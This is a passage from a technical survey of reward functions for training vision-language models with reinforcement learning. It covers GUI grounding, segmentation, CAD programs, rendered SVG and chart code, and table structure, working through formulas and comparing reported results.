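A model that operates a computer has to turn an instruction such as "open the print dialog" into a place to click. Benchmarks for this task, known as GUI grounding, count a prediction as correct if its centre falls inside the right button or icon. The simplest reward applies the same rule, giving 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, so a click one pixel outside the button scores the same as one on the other side of the screen.

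Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *GUI-G²*, replace the rule with a Gaussian, a bell-shaped score that is highest at the element's centre:

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{(x - x^*)^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{(y - y^*)^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right).$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the centre of the predicted box and $(x^*, y^*)$ is the centre of the element. The spreads $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are half the element's width and height. A 20-pixel horizontal error therefore earns 0.92 on a button 100 pixels wide and 0.14 on an icon 20 pixels wide, where IoU gave 0.67 and 0. A click on the left or right edge earns 0.61 whatever the element's size.

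A second term treats the predicted and reference boxes as two such bell curves and measures their overlap with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, the integral of the square root of their product. This term penalizes errors in size much less than IoU does. A correctly centred box that is twice too wide has an IoU of 0.5 but scores 0.89 on this term. The full reward is the sum of the two terms.

Tang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM on about 100,000 examples and tested it on the ScreenSpot-v2 benchmark:

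| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 if the centre is inside the element | 87.4 |
| 1 if IoU exceeds 0.5 | 85.8 |
| Gaussian, but 0 outside the element | 88.4 |
| Gaussian with the same spread for all elements | 87.8 |
| Gaussian everywhere, point term only | 92.1 |
| Gaussian everywhere, both terms | 93.3 |

The most informative comparison is between 88.4 and 93.3, because the formula is the same and only the credit for near misses differs. The result for a fixed spread suggests that scaling the spread with element size matters about as much as that credit.

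These gaps may be somewhat too large. The paper's comparison table lists the untrained model at 88.8, above both hit-or-miss runs, and UI-R1-E, a smaller model from a line of work with hit-or-miss rewards, at 89.5. The paper also reports 91.4, about two points from the main result, for a setting described the same way as the main one, with a spread of half the width and height. Either the description is wrong or results vary by that much between runs, in which case the 1.2-point benefit of the second term is uncertain. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional software, the trained model scored 47.5, compared with 38.1 for a model ten times its size and 47.3 for SE-GUI, which uses a simpler reward based on distance.

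The Gaussian pushes the flat region outwards but doesn't remove it. For the 100-pixel button, a click 300 pixels away earns about 0.00000002. Differences of that size would be negligible next to the small constant that implementations add to the denominator of the advantage, so the policy still learns almost nothing from a group of distant misses.

Tang and colleagues also trained a version that had to reason in words before answering, with a format reward for doing so, but it reached only 88.7. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning can help on complicated visual tasks and hurt on simple ones, so a format reward for reasoning is worth testing before adding it to a localisation task.

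### Masks

The goal of segmentation is a mask that marks every pixel belonging to the object. The IoU formula stays the same, with pixel counts as areas. VLMs write text, so most systems have the VLM write a box and a few points, then pass these to SAM or SAM 2, which turns them into a mask. *EVEREST* (2026), which segments places in urban scenes by their social function, uses reinforcement learning because no gradient can pass from the mask back through these steps to the VLM.

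Liu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Seg-Zero*, avoid running SAM 2 during training by scoring only the hints. Besides two format rewards, the policy gets 1 point for each of the following:

- the predicted box has an IoU above 0.5 with the box around the reference mask
- the distance between the two boxes' coordinates is under 10 pixels
- the predicted points lie inside the box and within 100 pixels of the reference points.

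With 9,000 training examples, the mask score on ReasonSeg, a benchmark of indirect descriptions, rose from 47.6 to 53.8, while SFT lowered it to 44.9. Nearly all of the gain came from the box. The score was 53.6 with a box and no points, and 45.5 with points alone, which is below the untrained model. Perhaps the points add so little because 100 pixels is a loose tolerance for 840-by-840 images.

Scoring hints takes little compute, but a good box doesn't guarantee a good mask. If a man is holding a dog, one box can fit both, and the segmentation model may pick the wrong one. *SAM-R1* (2025) therefore uses SAM to provide the reward, and reports strong results from only 3,000 training examples. *GenSeg-R1* (2026) has one variant for each approach. The first bases its reward on coordinate distances, without running another model. The second runs SAM 2 on every rollout and gives the mask's IoU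 a weight of 5. It also gives a reward of 10 for correctly answering that the described object is not in the picture, a case that IoU can't score usefully because the reference mask is empty.

A VLM can also write the mask itself. In *From Pixels to Hierarchical Sequences* (2026), the model writes a compressed code that describes the image as nested squares, and a fixed program decodes it into a mask. Codes that break the grammar get an IoU of 0. The method ranks rollouts by IoU and trains a separate reward model on the rankings. That model, rather than the IoU score itself, supplies the reward for GRPO.

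### Thresholded or continuous scores

The systems above turn IoU into a reward in different ways, and *VideoSEG-O3* (2026), which segments objects in video, uses another rule. Its reward is −1 for an IoU up to 0.2, 0 for an IoU above 0.2 and up to 0.4, and $3(\text{IoU} - 0.4)$ above that, capped at 1.5. The table applies each rule to the same five IoU values.

| IoU | Continuous | *Visual-RFT++* (0 below 0.5) | *Seg-Zero* (1 above 0.5) | *VideoSEG-O3* |
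|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 1.50 |

A hard threshold gives every rollout in a group the same reward whenever they all fall on the same side of it. Four boxes with overlaps of 0.55, 0.65, 0.80 and 0.95 all earn 1, so the reward does not push the policy toward the last. But reference boxes are only accurate to a few pixels, so a continuous score can turn a meaningless difference, such as 0.94 against 0.95, into a large advantage. A threshold or a cap removes this noise. *VideoSEG-O3* gives stability as its reason for using tiers.

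Sun and colleagues' *Dr. Seg* still has the best direct test of continuous scores, which helped on the simpler benchmarks and hurt slightly on the harder one. Shen and colleagues' runs offer a weaker comparison, because surplus boxes spoiled both. Using average precision at a single threshold of 0.5 as the reward did slightly worse than using mAP, which also averages over stricter thresholds (11.4 against 11.8). *Visual-RFT++* varied its cutoff and got the best detection results at 0.5. A lower cutoff rewarded poor matches, and a higher one left too few boxes with any reward.

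Continuous IoU is therefore a sensible default for a single object. With several objects, an IoU cutoff also stops a box that barely overlaps an object from counting as a detection.

### Solids from CAD programs

Computer-aided design (CAD) programs describe a mechanical part as a series of operations, such as drawing a rectangle, extruding it into a block and cutting a hole. A VLM can write such a program from a drawing or photograph, often in CadQuery, a Python library. Running the program produces a solid $S$, which a reward function can compare with the reference solid $S^*$ by volume:

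$$R = \frac{\text{vol}(S \cap S^*)}{\text{vol}(S \cup S^*)}.$$

*Ortho2CAD* (2026), which works from engineering drawings, uses this reward with GRPO and subtracts only the group mean. Training this way needs no reference programs, which is useful because many collections of parts contain only the finished geometry. That is enough to compute the reward but not to run SFT.

Volume IoU falls quickly when a shape is out of position. A cube shifted by 20 percent of its width along one axis has an IoU of 0.67, and one shifted by 20 percent along all three axes has an IoU of 0.34. *From Intent to Execution* (2025) describes this sensitivity as an advantage for industrial parts. CAD researchers usually also report the Chamfer distance, which averages the distances between points on one shape and the nearest points on the other. It keeps growing as two solids move apart, so it distinguishes a near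 miss from a distant one even when both have an IoU of 0.

Reinforcement learning has helped most by reducing the number of programs that don't run. In *cadrille* (2025), which reconstructs parts from several views, reinforcement learning cut the share of invalid programs from 7.7 to 0.1 percent and the Chamfer distance from 0.81 to 0.57. Direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of better and worse outputs instead of fresh rollouts, roughly halved the invalid share but left accuracy about the same.

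*CADENA* (2026) compared several rewards under one training setup. Plain IoU gave average overlaps of 0.96, 0.93 and 0.91 on three collections of parts. A reward that weights precision and recall separately was competitive, and with 90 percent of the weight on precision it beat IoU on the third collection. Adding a KL penalty to the IoU reward improved the average overlap and reduced invalid programs on samples from all three, but worsened the median Chamfer distance. *GACO-CAD* (2025) lowers the weight on IoU from 0.8 to 0.5 during training and raises the weight on a reward for short programs from 0 to 0.4, so the policy learns to get the shape right before it learns to write short programs.

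Volumetric IoU is insensitive to small features. In a plate of 100 by 100 millimetres with four screw holes, each 5 millimetres across, the holes take up 0.8 percent of the area. A program that omits all four still scores 0.992, even though the part can't be bolted to anything. A continuous IoU reward gives a higher score to the plate with holes, but a 1-millimetre error in the plate's width lowers the reward more than omitting the holes does.

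*ConCAD* (2026) addresses part of this problem by adding a reward for geometric constraints that it reads from the program's code. Adding this to a reward for code that runs and for volume IoU raised the average overlap from 0.700 to 0.734 and the score for satisfying constraints from 0.897 to 0.913. Rewarding that constraint score directly, as measured on the finished solid, gave lower scores of 0.702 for overlap and 0.910 for constraints.

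## Rewards from rendering the output and comparing images

Like a CAD program, code that draws a flat picture such as an icon, a chart or a web page has to run before its output can be scored. In these tasks the input image is also the target, so a reward function can render the policy's code, compare the result with the input image and return a score without any reference code. The hard part is choosing the comparison, because two pictures can match in nearly every pixel and still differ in the part that matters.

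### One training step in RLRF

Rodriguez and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Rendering Feedback (RLRF). They first teach Qwen2.5-VL, an open family of VLMs, to write SVG by SFT on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG files. For reinforcement learning they select 20,000 visually rich drawings with more than 500 tokens of code each, and repeat four steps:

1. The policy receives 32 images and writes 64 SVG programs for each.
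2. CairoSVG, an ordinary SVG renderer, turns each program into an image.
3. Several reward functions compare that image with the input, and a weighted sum of their scores gives the rollout's reward.
4. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the 64 rollouts for the same image and updates the policy.

Each step scores 2,048 drawings. A full run has 500 steps, uses 16,000 images and takes about three days on 32 H100 GPUs. The objective includes a KL penalty, but its weight is zero in these runs. Apart from a term that discourages long code, every reward depends only on the two images being compared. The four image rewards are a pixel comparison, DreamSim (which compares pretrained features), and a version of each that works on outlines.

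### The pixel reward is a correlation

The pixel reward starts by normalising both images, which means subtracting each image's mean value and dividing by its standard deviation. It then takes the average squared difference over the $N$ pixel values:

$$R_{\text{img}} = \text{clip}\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2,\ -1,\ 1\right),$$

where $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the normalised values of the input and the rendered image. Rodriguez and colleagues normalise so that large uniform areas and differences in exposure count for less.

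This formula has a simpler form. After normalisation the average of $a_i^2$ is 1, and so is the average of $b_i^2$. The average of $a_i b_i$ is the correlation $r$ between the two images. Expanding the square gives

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(a_i - b_i)^2 = 1 + 1 - 2r,$$

so before clipping the reward is $1 - (2 - 2r) = 2r - 1$. Identical images score 1, a correlation of 0.5 scores 0, and any correlation of 0 or less scores -1.

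Correlation doesn't change when an image is made lighter or lower in contrast. If the target is a black circle on white and the policy draws a pale grey circle in the same place, the correlation and the reward are both 1. This makes sense for comparing two exposures of one photograph, but less sense for an icon, where the shade may be part of the design.

Thin lines cause a worse problem. Suppose the target is a black vertical line, one pixel wide, on a white canvas of 100 by 100 pixels, and the policy draws the same line two pixels to the right. In each image a fraction $p = 0.01$ of the pixels is black, and the two lines don't overlap. The correlation is then $-p/(1-p)$, about -0.01, and the reward is -1 after clipping.

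A blank canvas has a standard deviation of 0, so its reward depends on how the code avoids dividing by zero. Implementations commonly add a tiny constant to the denominator, which maps a uniform image to all zeros. The average squared difference is then the average of $a_i^2$, which is 1, so the blank canvas gets a reward of 0.

| Output | Correlation with the target | Pixel reward |
|---|---|---|
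| Line 1 pixel wide, 2 pixels off | -0.01 | -1 |
| Line 4 pixels wide, 2 pixels off | 0.48 | -0.04 |
| Line 10 pixels wide, 2 pixels off | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| Line 40 pixels wide, 2 pixels off | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Blank canvas | undefined | 0 |

(In each row the target is a line of the same width in the right place.)

Under that convention, the policy earns a higher reward for drawing nothing than for drawing a thin line slightly out of place, or anything else whose correlation with the target is below 0.5. Kaduri and colleagues reuse this pixel reward but give blank and malformed SVGs a score of -1. This removes the advantage of drawing nothing, but the misplaced line still scores no better than the blank canvas. A group of such near misses gives the policy no learning signal, as with boxes that don't overlap the reference.

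### Outlines and blur

The second reward applies the same formula to edge maps of the two images. RLRF makes these maps with a Canny edge detector, a standard program that finds sharp changes in brightness. It then thickens each edge by a pixel on either side and applies a Gaussian blur 13 pixels wide, so that edges that were close but not touching partly overlap.

To work out the effect on the one-pixel line, suppose the detector marks it as a single edge one pixel wide and the blur has a spread of 2.3 pixels, the default for this size in the OpenCV image library.

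| Distance from the right place (pixels) | Plain pixel reward | Reward after thickening and blur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | -1 | 0.91 |
| 2 | -1 | 0.66 |
| 3 | -1 | 0.31 |
| 4 | -1 | -0.07 |
| 10 | -1 | -1 |

The blurred version rewards the policy for moving the line closer to its target when it is within several pixels, and a near miss now scores higher than a blank canvas. Beyond that range, the reward is still flat. The edge map also discards nearly all colour, since a red square and a blue one on white have the same outline, so it works better as an addition to the plain pixel reward than as a replacement.

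### DreamSim

DreamSim is a learned measure of how similar two images look to people. It passes each image through three pretrained encoders (CLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and DINOv2), joins their outputs into one vector, and applies a linear projection. It then compares the images by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

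Rodriguez and colleagues give the reward as

$$R_{\text{sim}} = 1 - 2 \times \text{sim},$$

and describe sim as a similarity between -1 and 1. Taken literally, this would give identical images a reward of -1 and push the policy away from the target. The formula only makes sense if "sim" is a distance, with 0 for identical images. If that distance is one minus the cosine, the reward becomes

$$1 - 2(1 - \cos) = 2\cos - 1.$$

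This reward has the same form as the pixel reward but uses encoder features instead of pixels. Both are cosines, since the correlation between two images is the cosine between their mean-centred pixel values. The fourth reward runs DreamSim on edge maps to emphasise shape over colour and texture.

### What RLRF achieved

On a test set of difficult drawings, reinforcement learning cut the 7-billion-parameter model's mean squared error (MSE) between pixels by more than half. Rodriguez and colleagues also tested it on emoji, letters and icons from collections that they had not used in training. Each cell gives the score after SFT and then after reinforcement learning:

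| Test set | MSE (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) | DINO (higher is better) | LPIPS (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVG-Stack-Hard | 8.60 → 4.01 | 79.4 → 89.2 | 93.0 → 96.3 | 16.6 → 9.7 |
| Emoji | 6.39 → 4.93 | 81.9 → 73.9 | 91.0 → 93.5 | 24.1 → 21.1 |
| Fonts | 7.71 → 4.73 | 88.9 → 88.1 | 91.1 → 93.7 | 10.3 → 7.4 |
| Icons | 6.16 → 7.38 | 88.3 → 81.6 | 85.2 → 90.0 | 13.4 → 12.1 |

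(SSIM compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows. DINO is the similarity of the two images' DINO features, and LPIPS is a distance between features of another network.)

The gains on the first row are large, but two of the measures are close to the rewards used in training. MSE is nearly the pixel reward, and DINOv2 is one of DreamSim's three encoders. SSIM and LPIPS, which are more independent of the rewards, also improved. Rodriguez and colleagues sample five programs per image at test time and keep the one with the lowest MSE, so a user who takes the first output should expect somewhat worse results.

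The icons are mostly sparse black line drawings on white. MSE and SSIM got worse on them while DINO and LPIPS improved, which Rodriguez and colleagues attribute to the many pixels that change when a thin stroke is slightly misaligned. The derivation above suggests a related cause in training, since the pixel reward gives little guidance on such images. SSIM also fell on emoji and slightly on fonts, although Rodriguez and colleagues write in the text that every measure improved for both.

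A conventional tracing program is still hard to beat on pixel accuracy alone. VTracer scores an MSE of 4.25 on SVG-Stack-Hard in under a second, but its code is about 12,900 tokens longer than the reference, while the trained 7-billion-parameter model's code is only about 250 tokens longer. The main reason to use a VLM here is to get short code that a person can edit.

### How much the choice of metric mattered

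Rodriguez and colleagues compared their rewards by training the 3-billion-parameter model on different combinations of them, for 800 steps each. The table gives the results for the best checkpoint of each run.

| Reward | MSE | LPIPS | SSIM | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 7.48 | 17.44 | 78.40 | 92.60 |
| Pixels | 4.77 | 10.90 | 88.25 | 95.85 |
| Pixels of edge maps | 4.60 | 10.95 | 88.30 | 95.60 |
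| Both pixel rewards | 4.50 | 10.95 | 88.25 | 95.65 |
| DreamSim | 4.90 | 11.30 | 87.90 | 95.90 |
| DreamSim on edge maps | 4.85 | 11.35 | 87.90 | 96.00 |
| Both edge rewards and length | 4.75 | 10.80 | 88.30 | 96.00 |
| All rewards | 4.55 | 10.75 | 88.45 | 96.00 |

Every run ends with an MSE between 4.50 and 4.90. Even the worst improves on SFT by 2.58, more than six times the gap between the worst and the best. (The paper's main results list the same SFT model at 9.48 instead of 7.48, with its other scores unchanged. If 9.48 is right, the choice of metric matters even less compared with the gain over SFT.) DreamSim never compares individual pixels, yet it comes within 0.13 of the plain pixel reward on MSE. The paper concludes that the full combination works best, but the differences are very small, and the two pixel rewards together have a slightly lower MSE.

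For these drawings, rewarding the policy with some reasonable score for its rendered output mattered far more than the choice of score. This is probably because the SFT model makes gross errors, such as looping code or misplaced shapes, which any of these measures penalises. No run rewards the policy only for producing code that renders, so the table can't show how much of the gain comes from comparing images. The table also has no separate results for thin-line drawings, where the derivation predicts that the rewards would differ most.

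### Why encoder features overlook small shifts

An encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, and its training determines which differences those numbers reflect. CLIP learns to match images with their captions. The caption "bar chart of monthly sales" stays true if one bar moves by two pixels, so this training does little to make CLIP's features register the move. DINO learns from images alone. It is trained to produce similar features for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same image, which directly makes the features less sensitive to position and colour.

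Resizing also hides small differences between images, because encoders commonly take images only a few hundred pixels wide. Shrinking a chart from 1,000 pixels to 224 turns a two-pixel shift into less than half a pixel and can make axis labels unreadable. The reward then usually compares one vector per image.

This insensitivity helps with thin lines, since a line two pixels off should keep nearly all of its similarity, but it also allows outputs with real errors to score highly. *Visual-ERM* (2026), which trains a judge model for vision-to-code, includes a chart with a DINO similarity above 0.99 despite errors in its colour bar, bubble positions and vertical axis. The CLIP similarities above 0.9 that Zheng and colleagues found for outputs with wrong labels and prices are the same kind of failure.

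### Comparing patches in VinciCoder

One remedy is to compare the images piece by piece at full resolution. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VinciCoder*, trained a single VLM to reproduce charts, web pages, icons, scientific figures and molecules in several programming languages. Their basic score for a target image $I_s$ and a rendered image $I_r$ is

$$R_v = \frac{1}{2}\big(\cos(\text{DINO}(I_s), \text{DINO}(I_r)) + 1\big).$$

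They resize the rendered image to the target's dimensions, cut both into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and compute this score for each pair of tiles. They also compute it for a small thumbnail of each whole image, to check the overall layout, and average all the scores. For example, a screenshot of 1,344 by 896 pixels has six tiles and a thumbnail, which give seven scores. The final reward is 0.9 times the average plus 0.1 for writing in the language the prompt asked for. The visual part is 0 if the code doesn't render.

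Because of the rescaling, two unrelated images with a cosine near 0 still score about 0.5, while code that fails to render scores 0. Suppose that seven rollouts in a group of eight have visual scores from 0.92 to 0.98 in steps of 0.01, and the eighth fails. The failure gets an advantage of about -2.6, the worst picture gets 0.28 and the best gets 0.47. Without the failed rollout, the worst and best would get -1.5 and 1.5. A single failure therefore shrinks the gap between the best and worst pictures from 3 to about 0.2. Until failures become rare, training mainly pushes the policy toward code that runs and only weakly toward better pictures.

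Zhao and colleagues tested their design against simpler rewards, starting each time from the same SFT model. In each table cell, the first number is the score for details and the second is the score for overall resemblance.

| Reward | Charts (ChartMimic) | Icons (UniSVG) | Web pages (Design2Code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (after SFT) | 75.8 / 78.6 | 78.2 / 91.0 | 86.5 / 87.0 |
| SSIM | 75.7 / 75.3 | 77.4 / 89.8 | 84.5 / 85.6 |
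| InternViT, an encoder trained with text | 77.9 / 78.1 | 77.1 / 90.6 | 86.3 / 87.9 |
| DINOv2, thumbnail only | 77.0 / 78.0 | 77.1 / 91.8 | 86.9 / 87.6 |
| DINOv2, tiles only | 77.8 / 78.9 | 76.9 / 91.8 | 87.4 / 88.3 |
| DINOv2, tiles and thumbnail | 78.3 / 79.8 | 77.0 / 92.0 | 88.2 / 89.1 |

The choice of metric made much more difference here than in RLRF. Training on SSIM lowered all six scores, so for this model a poor visual reward was worse than no reinforcement learning. SSIM may do so badly on charts and web pages because it measures local pixel patterns, and these images are largely white space, thin lines and small text. On charts, using the thumbnail alone put overall resemblance slightly below SFT, and adding tiles raised it to 1.2 points above SFT. Tiles made almost no difference on icons because those images are small enough to fit in one tile.

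Some of the other differences are only about a point. The detail score for icons fell with every reward, even SSIM, which makes up half of that score.

VinciCoder improved partly because its code ran more often. For LaTeX figures, the share of programs that rendered rose from 77.0 to 84.7 percent in the 7-billion-parameter model. Zhao and colleagues also found that the visual score rose during training when they counted only programs that ran, so the images themselves improved too.

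### Drawing from a caption

CLIP can compare an image with a text as well as with another image, because its training places matching images and captions close together in one feature space. This makes a visual reward possible when there is no target image. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a text-only model, to write SVG from captions. Their reward is

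$$R = R_{\text{format}}\,\big(\lambda_{\text{text}} R_{\text{text}} + \lambda_{\text{image}} R_{\text{image}}\big).$$

$R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response follows the template and its code renders, and 0 otherwise, so failing either condition makes the whole reward 0. $R_{\text{text}}$ is the cosine similarity between the caption and picture features, rescaled to between 0 and 1. If there is a reference image, $R_{\text{image}}$ compares the picture with it using DINOv2 and the same formula as in VinciCoder.

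The training set has about 95,000 captions, half from photographs and half from illustrations, and the policy never sees a reference program. On a benchmark that tests colours, shapes, positions and counts, scored by a judge model, the policy's average rose from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100. DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, scored 57.4, and the best proprietary model in the comparison scored 84.8. The trained policy scored 84.3 for giving objects the right colour but only 46.0 for texture, which is hard to express in SVG. The judge is separate from the encoders that provide the reward, so its scores are better evidence of improvement than a rise in CLIP similarity would be.

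The choice of encoder for the text score matters somewhat. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how accurately another model could answer questions about the finished pictures. This score was 0.325 before training, 0.545 with a small CLIP model as the reward, 0.571 with a larger one and 0.596 with SigLIP, a successor to CLIP. A larger SigLIP scored slightly lower, at 0.589. Adding DINOv2 rewards left the score between 0.594 and 0.597, slightly improved predicted human preference in most cases and made the outputs less varied.

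The policy also learned the encoder's biases. With CLIP it tended to use plain named colours such as red and blue, and with SigLIP it used muted shades. It also began to add details that were not in the caption, such as sprinkles on a cake. Chen, Zhang and colleagues welcome this as a sign of richer scenes, but such additions would be errors when the task is to reproduce an image.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that CLIP-based rewards were not effective in their experiments with captions, which they attribute to the difference between flat vector drawings and the natural images CLIP was trained on. They used a VLM as a judge instead. Their result is hard to fully reconcile with that of Chen, Zhang and colleagues, who got a large improvement with even the small CLIP model. But Chen, Zhang and colleagues started with Qwen-2.5-7B, which could barely draw before training, so a coarse signal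 may have been enough to help it. Rodriguez and colleagues started with the newer Qwen3-8B.

When a VLM describes an image, the CLIP similarity between the image and the description can serve as a reward without a reference caption. The standard CLIP model accepts at most 77 tokens of text, so this reward suits short captions better than detailed descriptions. A fluent caption that swaps the positions of two objects may also receive almost as high a reward as a correct one.

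### Rewarding each part of the drawing

All of these rewards score the finished picture, and GRPO gives every token in the program the same advantage. Kaduri and colleagues' IR4RL method, from September 2026, replaces this with a more local signal. An unfinished SVG program can be rendered once its missing closing tags are added, so the method can score the picture before and after each drawing command. The change in score indicates whether that command helped.

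Let $b_j$ be the position of the token that completes the $j$-th command, and let $F_j$ be the visual score of the program up to that point. The reward for the command is

$$\Delta_j = F_j - F_{j-1},$$

where $F_0$ is the score of an empty canvas. For SVG, the visual score is RLRF's pixel reward with blank images set to -1. This convention matters more here than in RLRF. If an empty canvas scored 0, a correct first stroke with a correlation of 0.3 would lower the score to -0.4 and earn a penalty.

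The change in score arrives only when a command is complete, so the method passes it back to earlier tokens with a weight that shrinks with distance:

$$A_t^{\text{process}} = \sum_{j:\, b_j \ge t} \lambda^{\,b_j - t}\, \Delta_j.$$

The full advantage of token $t$ is $A^{\text{outcome}} + \alpha A_t^{\text{process}}$, where $A^{\text{outcome}}$ is the usual GRPO advantage for the finished picture. Kaduri and colleagues got the best results with $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 10$.

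Suppose a program has three commands of seven tokens each, and the third spoils part of the picture:

| After command | Visual score | Change | Process advantage of the command's last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | -1 | | |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.32 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.3 | -0.3 | -0.30 |

If the finished picture is better than the group average, with an outcome advantage of 0.5, ordinary GRPO makes all three commands more likely. With the process term, the last token of the third command gets an advantage of 0.5 + 10 × (-0.30) = -2.5, so training makes that bad command less likely and still reinforces the other two.

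Passing rewards back also helps with commands that lower the score only temporarily. The renderer fills an unfinished shape in black until the policy has written its colour, so the first strokes of a yellow sun may lower the score. The later improvement offsets part of that penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the changes would add up to the final score minus the score just before the token's own command, and most of the local information would be lost. Performance was worse at that setting.

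Kaduri and colleagues applied this to OmniSVG-4B, a VLM for vector graphics, with only 700 training images and 16 rollouts per image. The results are from MMSVGBench, a benchmark of illustrations and icons:

| Training | Illustrations: MSE | Illustrations: DINO | Icons: MSE | Icons: DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.11 | 85.48 | 5.80 | 89.21 |
| SFT on the model's own best samples | 4.60 | 92.20 | 2.57 | 96.55 |
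| Outcome reward only | 5.08 | 92.85 | 4.12 | 95.68 |
| Process reward only | 2.27 | 95.89 | 2.20 | 97.35 |
| Both | 1.17 | 97.48 | 1.23 | 98.26 |

Using both rewards cut MSE by 70 to 77 percent compared with the outcome reward alone, and reduced the average length of the code for illustrations from 5,700 tokens to 2,500. People shown both models' outputs next to the target preferred the combined version in 74 percent of comparisons. Rendering after every command also worked better than rendering less often.

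The outcome-only baseline may be weaker than it could have been. It barely improved MSE on illustrations, whereas RLRF halved MSE on a different test set, using four times as many rollouts per image. Fine-tuning on the model's own best samples, a much simpler method, had a lower MSE on both sets. Kaduri and colleagues built the baseline themselves because RLRF's code was not public. The evaluation also limits outputs to 2,048 tokens in OmniSVG's compact notation, which may have cut off some longer programs from the other models.

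The gains were smaller for TikZ, a LaTeX language for scientific figures. The visual score was computed by matching patches of the two images in an encoder's feature space, because pixel differences are a poor measure of similarity between diagrams. DreamSim similarity was 80.3 after SFT, 83.9 with the outcome reward and 86.9 with the process reward added. In a comparison at 30 percent of the training schedule, the process reward alone scored only slightly higher than the outcome reward (81.1 against 80.9), and the combination scored 83.8. The strong results from the process reward alone may therefore be specific to SVG.

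Kaduri and colleagues also sampled many programs per image and kept the best. Their model's lead shrank as the number of samples grew, which suggests that training mostly makes the model produce good drawings more often and does less to add drawings that the starting model could never have produced. Chen, Zhang and colleagues are more optimistic about training for captions. They estimate that an early checkpoint would need at least a million samples per caption to match later ones, although they extrapolated this figure from a fitted line, far beyond the number of samples they took.

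Intermediate scoring adds computation during training but not when the model is used. About 15 percent of tokens in this version of SVG end a drawing command, so a 1,000-token program needs about 150 renders instead of one. The method also requires that unfinished code can run and that finished parts stay in place. Web pages, which Kaduri and colleagues suggest as a future application, often break the second condition because a new element can push earlier ones down the page and change the score of code that was already correct.

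## Rewards from comparing parsed structure

Some details are easier to read from code than from the picture it produces. Chart code contains the exact colour of each bar and the wording of each label, and an HTML table lists its cells row by row. Structural rewards parse the output and the reference into such parts, match the parts, and score how well each pair agrees. This usually takes little computation and shows which part is wrong. However, developers need a parser for every format and a reference that the parser can read, which normally means code as well as an image. A score computed from code can also miss faults that appear only in the picture, such as overlapping labels.

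### Tables as trees

HTML describes a table as a tree. The table is the root, the rows are its branches and the cells are the leaves. Zhong, ShafieiBavani and Jimeno Yepes (2019), in *Image-based table recognition*, used this to define tree-edit-distance-based similarity (TEDS):

$$\text{TEDS}(T_a, T_b) = 1 - \frac{\text{EditDist}(T_a, T_b)}{\max(|T_a|, |T_b|)},$$

where $|T|$ is the number of nodes in a tree. EditDist is the lowest total cost of turning one tree into the other with these edits:

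- Inserting or deleting a node costs 1.
- Replacing a node with a different kind of node costs 1, and so does replacing a cell with one that spans a different number of rows or columns.
- Replacing a cell with another of the same span costs the normalised edit distance between their texts, from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common.

(The paper calls the last cost a "similarity", but only a distance gives identical cells a cost of 0.)

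The tree for a table with 5 rows and 4 columns has 26 nodes (one root, 5 rows and 20 cells). If the policy misreads "1,204" as "1,304", one character in five is wrong, so the edit distance is 0.2 and TEDS is 1 − 0.2/26, or about 0.992. (Zhong and colleagues' trees also have a node for the header and one for the body, which makes 28 nodes and a score of 0.993.) The last column below shows TEDS-Struct, which *PubTables-v2* (2025) describes as a version of TEDS that ignores the text in the cells.

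| Error | Cost of the edits | TEDS | TEDS-Struct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1,204" misread as "1,304" | 0.2 | 0.992 | 1 |
| "1,204" written without its comma | 0.2 | 0.992 | 1 |
| One header cell split into two | 2 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| One row missing | 5 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| Right layout, but every text entirely wrong | 20 | 0.231 | 1 |

TEDS ranks layout errors well. The measure it replaced listed pairs of neighbouring cells and counted exact matches. Zhong and colleagues moved 90 percent of one table's header cells down by different amounts, which turned the header into a staircase. The older measure still gave 80.3 percent, while TEDS fell to 34.9 percent. When they changed about 10 percent of the characters in another table, the older measure fell to 19.1 percent and TEDS only to 93.2 percent.

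TEDS is much weaker at scoring the numbers in a table. It penalizes a wrong digit exactly as much as a missing comma, and the penalty shrinks as the table grows. Suppose a group of four rollouts contains a perfect table, one with a wrong digit and two that lack a row. After GRPO divides by the standard deviation, their advantages are 1.04, 0.96, −1.00 and −1.00. Training reinforces the wrong number almost as strongly as the right one until missing rows become rare.

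Papers also define TEDS differently, so their scores are not always comparable. *LIFT* (2026) divides the edit distance by the sum of the two tree sizes instead of the larger one, and counts any change to a string as one full edit. In the same 26-node example, the misread digit then scores 0.981 (1 − 1/52), and the missing row scores 0.894 instead of 0.808.

### A structural and a visual reward for LaTeX tables

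Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Table2LaTeX-RL*, trained VLMs to turn pictures of tables into LaTeX. They first ran SFT on 1.2 million tables from the source files of scientific papers, then GRPO on 5,936 tables with more than 160 cells each. Their structural reward converts the policy's LaTeX and the reference into HTML and computes TEDS-Struct. Their visual reward compiles both and compares the images. Both rewards are pass-or-fail:

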